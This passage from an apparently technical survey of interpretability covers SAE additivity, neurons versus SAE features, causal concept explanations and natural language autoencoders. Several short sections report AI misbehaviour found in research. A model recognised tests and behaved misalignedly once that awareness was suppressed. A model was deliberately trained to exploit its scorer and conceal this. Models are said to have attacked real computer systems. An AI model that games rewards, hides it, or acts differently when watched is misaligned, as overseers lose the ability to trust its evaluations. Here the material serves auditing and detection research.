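They compared SAE features with random rotations of the same features. A rotation blends the sixteen contributions into sixteen new ones that span the same space and have the same total. The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median was 0.0218 with SAE features and 0.1196 with rotated ones, so separate effects explained about 98% and 88% of the variation, respectively, for a typical prompt. Since the space, the total and the rest of the network were the same, the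 advantage must come from the directions the SAE learned.

Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predictions in every case. Ma and colleagues measure the predictions by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the subsets. Addition alone already ranked the subsets very well, with an average rank fidelity of 0.9782, and the pair terms raised it to 0.9959. Recalling facts was less additive than copying or agreement in all three models.

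Steering was far less additive. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of sixteen published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Adding up the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, with a rank fidelity of 0.5874. Including the effects of pairs raised the fidelity to 0.7790 but still left 39% unexplained. Steering adds directions that the activation might not otherwise contain, so it may push the network further from its normal range, where non-linear steps matter more.

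Including pairs also makes an explanation longer. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so the pairwise model has 137 terms, compared with 17 in the additive model. An algorithm that selects which features to steer can use all 137, but a person trying to understand the network would probably want only the few largest.

Low residuals do not show that the sixteen features explain the output, because Ma and colleagues held everything else in the activation fixed, including the other features and the remainder that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose two features each add 1 to the right word's score, but only while the remainder is present. The residual would be 0 with the remainder in place, even though neither feature does anything without it. The additive account would then be correct only in the presence of a remainder that nobody has described.

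Omitting just the remainder made GPT-4's predictions much worse in the test described earlier. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting an SAE at even one layer usually does this kind of damage, and that a circuit of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers. SAEs have changed since 2024, but better reconstruction would not by itself make the features' effects additive. Across six SAEs for one small model, Ma and colleagues found that the additivity residual was associated with mistakes about whether removing features would raise or lower the response (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43), while reconstruction error was not (−0.11 to −0.01).

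The main measurements also came from late layers, where features have little computation left in which to interact. In eight of nine comparisons, the residual was lower in a late layer than in an early one. The rotated features showed a similar drop, so the shorter path to the output explains part of it. A graph that runs from the first layers to the last has many more places where effects can fail to add up.

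### SAE features or neurons?

The unexplained remainder is one reason to return to neurons as units of explanation. A feed-forward layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant bias if the layer has one. Each contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed output vector. Splitting the output into neurons therefore leaves no remainder, although their effects can still interact in later layers.

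Researchers had turned away from neurons because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which features overlap across the same neurons, and researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate them.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He had helped to collect the original evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there to be recovered later. He now says that no later neuron recovers it. He also retrained the image network InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's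 last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his view that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate poles because they can have different roles. He thinks most apparent mixtures of jobs arise when a neuron's job expands in small steps. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An earlier project, which he started at OpenAI in 2023, rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He presents the essay as a working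 hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how heavily weak activations are weighted.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable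 damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

Other groups had reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features, and traced circuits through neurons directly. This fits the benchmark result described earlier, that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating an algorithm's variables.

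Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for an unrelated question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John", which is the first word of the program's name and the name of the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

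The two sides may partly be describing different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects crowding in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers communicate, but not in the feed-forward neurons, where it would cause too much noise. If so, neurons could be suitable parts for explaining the feed-forward layers, but describing what passes between layers would still need something like an SAE.

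The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) objected that Goodfire had tested sparsity on only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, it measured 23 models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Goodfire had tested, 7.8% of the neurons in the selected groups were kept, but about 18% of all active neurons were, because Goodfire had left one always-active group untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens into groups before the neurons receive them.

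No one could read a list of 286,000 neurons as an explanation. The standard is demanding, though, because it requires including everything that affects the whole prediction, and a circuit for one behaviour may need far fewer neurons. The growing number is stronger evidence against large models being easy to understand than against neurons as units of explanation, because the study did not measure how many SAE features the same models would need.

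Evidence from image networks is mixed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* relies on a redesigned network, but *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an early image classifier. It compared explanations based on neurons with explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations reflected the network's function less completely and were harder for people to understand. Because AlexNet is old, Cammarata could attribute this result to its design.

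*Media Monitor* also reports two broader criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internal workings. Hilton could be right even if 90% of neurons have a short description, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not tell us how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

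Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* takes a third option, splitting a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. It does this partly because neurons and attention heads do not always correspond to single interpretable computations.

Neurons now look like a reasonable choice of parts for feed-forward layers, and their poor scores in 2023 were probably due largely to weak tools. It is less clear whether they are better than SAE features for explanation. Ma and colleagues compared SAE features only with random blends, a weak baseline. Running the same test on neurons would show whether their effects are closer to additive than those of SAE features.

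### Why two large teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues wrote that this goal still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding. They did not claim that the ambitious work was useless or should stop.

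The team's experience with SAEs was part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and improved how accurately they reconstruct activations, but could not tell how a given improvement affected their understanding of a model. Tests on concrete tasks were more informative and often disappointing. The team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. SAEs were also poor at removing knowledge from a model.

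Google DeepMind's team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal and tries simple methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but was also good at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They needed only one direction and a way to measure its effect, not a full list of the model's parts. The DeepMind team still finds SAEs useful for discovering things it did not think to look for.

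Some readers of the announcement objected that scientific breakthroughs rarely come from work chosen for its near-term use, since nobody can predict what a new theory will be good for. This is a fair point about the long run, but the team's complaint was that the measures used in SAE research did not show whether it was making progress, and research driven by curiosity alone would not solve that problem.

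A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change by the Anthropic team that had developed attribution graphs. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult and other needs have become more urgent. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have done things like attack real computer systems. The team therefore prefers research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

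It now relies more on tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect of small changes in a layer to read out the concepts in an activation as words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest data from that average and more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Work on parts also continues. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented a new kind of SAE that averages over a whole turn of a conversation, and Shone and Dunlap did their work on neurons in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

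## How does a causal representation show what would have changed the output?

Someone whose job application a model has rejected wants to know, in familiar terms, what would have changed the decision, such as "If you had had a degree, the model would have put you on the shortlist." A list of the model's internal parts is of little use to them. An explanation of how the output would have differed if a concept had been different is a counterfactual explanation, which belongs on the top rung of the causal ladder.

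Such an explanation combines two causal steps. First, a concept in the world affects the input. For example, having a degree changes what a person writes in their CV. Second, the input determines the network's output. A mistake about either step can make the explanation wrong.

### Causal effect and correlation

The usual definition comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. For a model f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

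CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over the inputs x that would result if someone set the concept to that value. A correlation drops the "do". It compares inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that happen to lack it.

Goyal and colleagues showed that a concept can correlate with a network's output without affecting it. They trained a network to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. If the two kinds of bar are equally common, a perfect classifier answers "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones, so colour seems to have a large effect. But the trained network gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method that measures how sensitive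 the output is to movement along a concept's direction in the activations, gave colour a score of 1.0, although it had correctly given 0 on a dataset with balanced colours.

### Why the links among concepts matter

The definition assumes that one can switch a single concept and leave the others alone. This is easy with coloured bars, but with people it involves an unstated choice about what to hold fixed.

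Suppose a hiring model gives a CV 2 points for a degree and nothing for experience. Of the experienced applicants 80% have degrees, and of the others 30% do. The average scores are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, a difference of 1.0. The direct effect of experience, which is its effect when the degree stays fixed, is 0. The total effect also counts whatever experience changes along the way, and it depends on why the two go together:

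| Why experience and degrees go together | Direct effect of experience | Total effect of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Experience leads to degrees, because employers pay for courses | 0 | 1.0 |
| Degrees lead to experience, because graduates find jobs more easily | 0 | 0 |
| Wealthy parents help with both | 0 | 0 |

The model and the applicants' records are identical in all three rows, so studying the network's internals cannot distinguish the rows. The statement "More experience would have raised your score" is true only in the first row. There, the degree is a mediator, which means it carries the effect of experience to the score. In the second row, the degree is a confounder, which means it influences both experience and the score.

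An explanation for one person also requires an assumption about how experience affects whether that person has a degree. For example, an applicant might have neither experience nor a degree. Under the first row, if experience never prevents anyone from having a degree, then 30% of people would have a degree either way, 50% only with experience and 20% never. This applicant is not in the first group, so the chance of gaining a degree is 50/70, and the expected gain is 1.43 points. If chance instead decides afresh whether an experienced person has a degree, the expected gain is 1.6 points, and applicants who already have a degree lose 0.4 points on average. The total effect over all inexperienced applicants is 1.0 points under both assumptions.

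### Causal models over extracted concepts

An early attempt to answer such questions from inside a network was *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, by Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg. They hoped that a user could eventually ask how likely a self-driving car would have been to turn right had there been no pedestrian. They worked with image classifiers, in four steps:

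1. They inserted three or four autoencoders at different depths. Each compressed a layer's activations into a small set of feature maps, which had to preserve the network's final answer and form smooth, compact patches.
2. They ran many images through the network, deleted each feature map at random with probability 0.1, and recorded what happened further on.
3. They averaged each map into one number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network, which is a causal model with probabilities attached. Each layer's variables depended only on those of the layer before.
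4. They ranked the features by expected causal effect, which is how much setting a feature changes the probability of an output compared with leaving it alone, averaged over the feature's likely values.

In a pedestrian detector, a feature that seemed to trace a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, while one that seemed to mark feet had an effect of only 0.0007. These labels are interpretations based on images in which the features were active. Averaging each feature map and putting the result into one of two bins also loses the feature's location and most of the information about its strength. Deleting the "feet" feature differs from photographing someone whose feet are hidden, because hiding the feet might change other features too.

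This method is now mainly of historical interest. Sparse autoencoders provide far more features, and researchers usually check attribution graphs by intervening on the network itself instead of querying a fitted model of it.

### Generators trained to find causes

Another early approach learned the concepts and their effects together. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained a generator g that draws images from two sets of independent random factors, α and β. The factors in α should influence the classifier's output Y, and those in β should cover everything else about the images. Training looks for the generator that maximises

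C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

The first term is the causal influence of α on the output. In the second, D measures how closely the generated images resemble the real data X, and λ sets the weight given to that resemblance. Without the second term, the generator could produce dramatic changes that never occur in real data. The researchers give the example of telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

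Mutual information measures the causal influence of the factors α on the output Y by how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. It normally measures correlation, but here it measures causal influence because the factors are independent and nothing else causes them. Y therefore has the same distribution whether we observe a value of α or set α to that value.

For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, the method used one factor in α and seven in β. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, and the classifier's output changed with them. Changing the factors in β altered thickness or slant without changing the output. A heat map of important pixels could not have separated the loops from the slant, because both involve the same pixels.

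The method's main weakness is that its mathematics relies on the factors being independent, so it cannot represent one factor causing another, such as experience leading to degrees. And if α has several factors, the rotation problem described earlier returns. Rotating these factors among themselves changes neither the overall distribution of generated images nor the factors' joint influence on the output, so the method can find the right set of causes without identifying each one.

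In a later version, *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention* (Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues, 2022) compressed a classifier's last hidden layer into a string of bits, flipped a bit that changed the predicted class, and trained a generator to draw the face before and after the flip. For a classifier of "attractive" faces, the drawings changed between young women and older men. This exposed a bias nobody had labelled in advance, although a person still had to look at the pictures and name the difference.

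For text, general-purpose language models have largely replaced such purpose-built generators. The user names the concept at the start, and the model can then rewrite a passage.

### Editing activations and texts

Today's methods mostly change either the part of an activation that encodes a concept or the input itself. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) intervenes on a concept's subspace. A related technique, LEACE, removes everything a linear probe could use to read the concept, disturbs the rest as little as possible, and takes the change in the output as the concept's effect. This works for a symptom, which can be absent, but makes little sense for a change from one occupation to another, because removal leaves no occupation at all. Correlated concepts also cause problems. In the hiring example, a direction that predicts experience would probably carry some information about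 degrees, so removing it could lower the score even though the model ignores experience.

Editing the input avoids having to find the concept inside the network. For chest X-rays, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) blacks out the box around an anatomical region and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. For text, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, prompt a language model to change one concept while holding the confounders fixed and letting the mediators vary. Measuring the direct effect requires holding the mediators fixed too. The prompt therefore has to include the assumed causal links among concepts.

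Writing a new text for every question is slow, so Gat and colleagues also tried matching, which is up to 1,000 times faster. Matching searches a collection for a real text that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise similar. To judge similarity, they trained a causal representation, an embedding that places a text close to correct edits of it and far from edits that changed the wrong concept. For a review that praises the food and decor but complains about a rude waiter, a version with a friendly waiter should be close, and a version that no longer mentions the decor should be far.

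All these text methods rely on an assumed causal model. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which uses generated counterfactuals to reduce bias, acknowledges that nobody can generally validate the true causal model and that its results depend on the assumed one.

### Scoring explanations against human edits

Scoring an explanation requires knowing the true effect, and for years no realistic dataset supplied it. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built one, *CEBaB*, from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote the reviews to change only the verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people then rated each text from one to five stars. The table shows the average change in stars when one verdict goes from negative to positive, for the human raters and for a BERT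 model trained to predict their ratings.

| Verdict changed | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects correctly but gives service and ambiance too much weight. A correct explanation of BERT should therefore report 1.42 for service, even though the correct figure for diners is 0.98.

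For each review, Abraham and colleagues measured the real effect of a rewrite as the model's output on the rewritten review minus its output on the original. An explanation method's error is the distance between that change and the change it predicted. They compared six published methods with a crude baseline, which finds a different review with the desired verdicts and uses the model's output on that review in place of its output on the rewritten one. The baseline was best overall, and only two of the six methods matched it on any measure. The comparison was uneven, because the baseline was given the direction in which the verdict had changed and several of the other methods were not. But methods that cannot use that information are poorly suited to answering what-if questions.

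*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) then used the dataset to build better explainers, training them on pairs of original and rewritten reviews. Gat and colleagues found that language models did very well without such training. Averaged over five models, the error was 0.30 for edits by ChatGPT and 0.28 for a small model trained on human edits. Matching with the causal representation had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the earlier baseline and 0.66 for a random match.

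They also proposed a minimum standard, order-faithfulness. An explanation meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They proved that counterfactual methods always meet this standard, while any method based only on observed data fails for some causal structure. The proof assumes that the edited text produces, on average, the same prediction as the real intervention would. Whether a language model's edits do so has to be tested empirically, and on CEBaB this was possible only by comparing them with edits by people.

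### LIBERTy

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the human editors with an explicit causal model. Its equations compute each concept from its causes plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns the full list of concepts into a text of about 300 words, using a persona and a template that make the texts more varied. To produce a counterfactual, LIBERTy keeps the original noise, persona and template, changes one concept, recomputes everything downstream of it and has GPT-4o write the text again with no randomness. This procedure follows the three steps of a proper counterfactual, which CEBaB's editors could only imitate.

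There are three datasets, each with at least eight concepts:

- **Workplace violence.** A model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse will experience violence.
- **Disease detection.** A model reads a forum post about symptoms and names the disease. Here the label causes the concepts, since the disease produces the symptoms.
- **CV screening.** A model rates a personal statement. Gender affects the correct rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience.

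Human checkers found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. The models to explain were DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, all trained on the task, plus Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which were not. The table gives averages over models and datasets. Order-faithfulness is now scored as the share of pairs of changes that the explanation orders correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

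| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, untrained-for-task DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
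| LEACE (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Language-model edits, the best method on CEBaB, ordered the effects no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues think this is because people and language models both make the smallest edit needed, so CEBaB partly measured how well a model imitates a human editor. In their own data, changing gender also shifts education and experience by amounts that only the equations determine. A language model editing the CV has no access to those amounts, just as it had no access to the 80% and 30% in the hiring example, whereas matching uses texts generated from the equations.

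This explanation is plausible, but a different prompt might have produced better edits. The researchers used a prompt that fixes confounders and lets mediators vary, and describe it as the best of four. In their comparison, however, a prompt that fixes every other concept scored slightly better (an error of 0.54 against 0.57, and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54). The gap is too small to put edits ahead of the best matching methods. The comparison suggests that telling the editor which concepts are mediators helped little, perhaps because the editor could not predict how much they should change.

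The winning method also had an advantage because it judges similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same task. Its order-faithfulness was highest, at 0.88, when the model being explained was also DeBERTa, and was 0.70 for GPT-4o. It ranked education, work experience and age as the concepts that most affect GPT-4o's ratings of CVs, but the true top three included race instead of age. An auditor relying on this ranking would have looked for age bias rather than race bias.

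The same data show how sensitive each model is to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama react less to demographic concepts than the trained models do, and they suspect that developers trained this in. But GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race in the nurse interviews than the true effect warranted (0.72 against 0.48). These are total effects, so they do not measure discrimination. A model that rated CVs on education and experience alone would still react to gender in this dataset, because gender changes both. Testing whether a model uses gender itself would require the direct effect.

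### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A language model can also explain its own answer by editing the input until, by its own account, the answer would change. Giving the model the edited text tests whether it does. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues ran this test on ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The table shows how often the edit actually changed the model's answer, averaged over three ways of prompting.

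| Task | Smallest Llama | Largest Llama | Smallest Qwen | Largest Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% | 89% | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | 20% | 89% | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also placed more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence for the answer. Asking the models to list the important words before editing usually produced smaller edits that agreed better with the human evidence, but it did not reliably change more answers. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, it lowered the success rate from 94% to 83%. The more plausible explanations were therefore less faithful there, which is the danger that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

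Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. General knowledge of reviews would also explain the results, and more simply. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any competent classifier's answer, so a model can succeed without self-knowledge. Testing each model's edits on the other nine would help to separate these explanations, because self-knowledge should make an edit work better on the model that produced it than on the others.

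More natural tests are becoming possible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real user conversations, proposes a cause and tests it by editing the prompt. It has produced thousands of explanations involving causes that nobody planted. These explanations cover only behaviour, so they can show that a phrase in the prompt affected the response, but not which internal steps produced the effect.

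### When an edit leaves normal territory

Editing a text or picture, like the swaps discussed earlier, can put a network in a state it would not normally reach. A black rectangle on an X-ray could lower the model's confidence because black rectangles are unusual, regardless of what the rectangle covers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found departures from normal activations across a wide range of methods for intervening inside the network. It also notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

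Swapping in values from real runs helps keep edits within the normal range, as does the realism term in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' generator. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a method that trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to pull an edited activation back towards normal ones. But this correction may also undo part of the edit, or change another concept that usually accompanies the edited one.

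Another option is to flag suspicious edits. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far an edited activation a lies from the mean μ of normal ones, allowing for their usual spread and correlations Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags distances above 2. This threshold makes sense only after adjusting for the number of dimensions, because a typical normally distributed activation with 768 dimensions has a D of about 28. The library then labels a flagged edit harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise. A genuine cause would also produce a large effect, so the "harmful" label is only a reason to investigate. To test such detectors, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds artificial pathways to real models. These pathways do nothing on the benchmark's ordinary prompts, so the researchers know which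 interventions succeed for the wrong reason.

Some questions can't be answered with normal inputs. In the hiring example, a fifth of experienced applicants have no degree, so many ordinary CVs can be used to measure the direct effect of experience. If every experienced applicant had a degree, separating the effects of experience and a degree would require inventing a kind of CV that the model had never processed. The score for that CV would reveal something about the model, and could matter if such applicants appeared later, but it would not explain how the model had scored anyone so far.

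## Can internal activity be put into words, and are the words true?

Researchers can now train a language model to describe another model's activations in fluent English. The descriptions usually get the general subject right and have helped auditors find real faults, but most of their specific claims have no support in the text the other model was reading. The usual training score cannot detect these errors because it measures only whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description.

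### Logical labels for neurons

An older method describes one neuron at a time with a logical formula. Mu and Andreas used an image classifier and a set of pictures in which people had marked the pixels showing "water", "river", "blue" and about 1,100 other concepts. They counted a neuron as active wherever its activity was in its top 0.5%, and scored each label by its overlap with the active pixels:

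overlap = (pixels where the neuron is active and the label applies) / (pixels where the neuron is active or the label applies)

A perfect label scores 1. The search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best labels, extends each by one concept using AND, OR or NOT, and repeats until the labels reach a maximum length. For one neuron, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16.

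Longer formulas fit better. The average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and rose little after that. Longer formulas can also correct a misleading label. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", but its ten-concept formula lists pitches, courts and baseball fields, so the neuron evidently detects sports grounds in general. But ten concepts take effort to read, and a person still has to notice what they have in common. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no concept. Even the longer formulas fit loosely. If a neuron and its label each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 0.099 means that they share only 18.

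These labels are compositional by construction, so it is clear what deleting "NOT blue" would change. They also lead to testable predictions. The neuron for non-blue water supports the answer "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, several networks answered "grotto" instead. But a formula only describes when a neuron is active, not whether the network detects "river" and "blue" separately and then combines them.

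### Natural language autoencoders

Free text removes the need for a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with English in place of the learned dictionary. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training works as follows:

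1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. **Describe.** The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt, and writes several alternative descriptions, each made up of a few short passages.
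3. **Reconstruct.** The reconstructor turns each description into an activation. The description's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so a smaller error earns a higher reward.
4. **Update.** Reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to that of the warm start.
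5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 with new activations.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The reward does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

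### What auditors have found

NLAs have been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent had to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. Agents with an NLA could do so without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining documents, where the flaws were openly described and easy to find. It did not significantly increase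 the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing changed the rate of flagging as expected.

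A common objection to all such methods is that they may be doing text inversion, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as rewriting the text that the model is processing without using the activation. Two results suggest that NLAs do more than this. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to the verbaliser, which named the word for most of the trained models, even at positions before the user's message. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every phrasing of the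 question, it did better reading NLA descriptions than reading the text itself.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test the edit on the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from both versions and used the difference Δ to steer the model:

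h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

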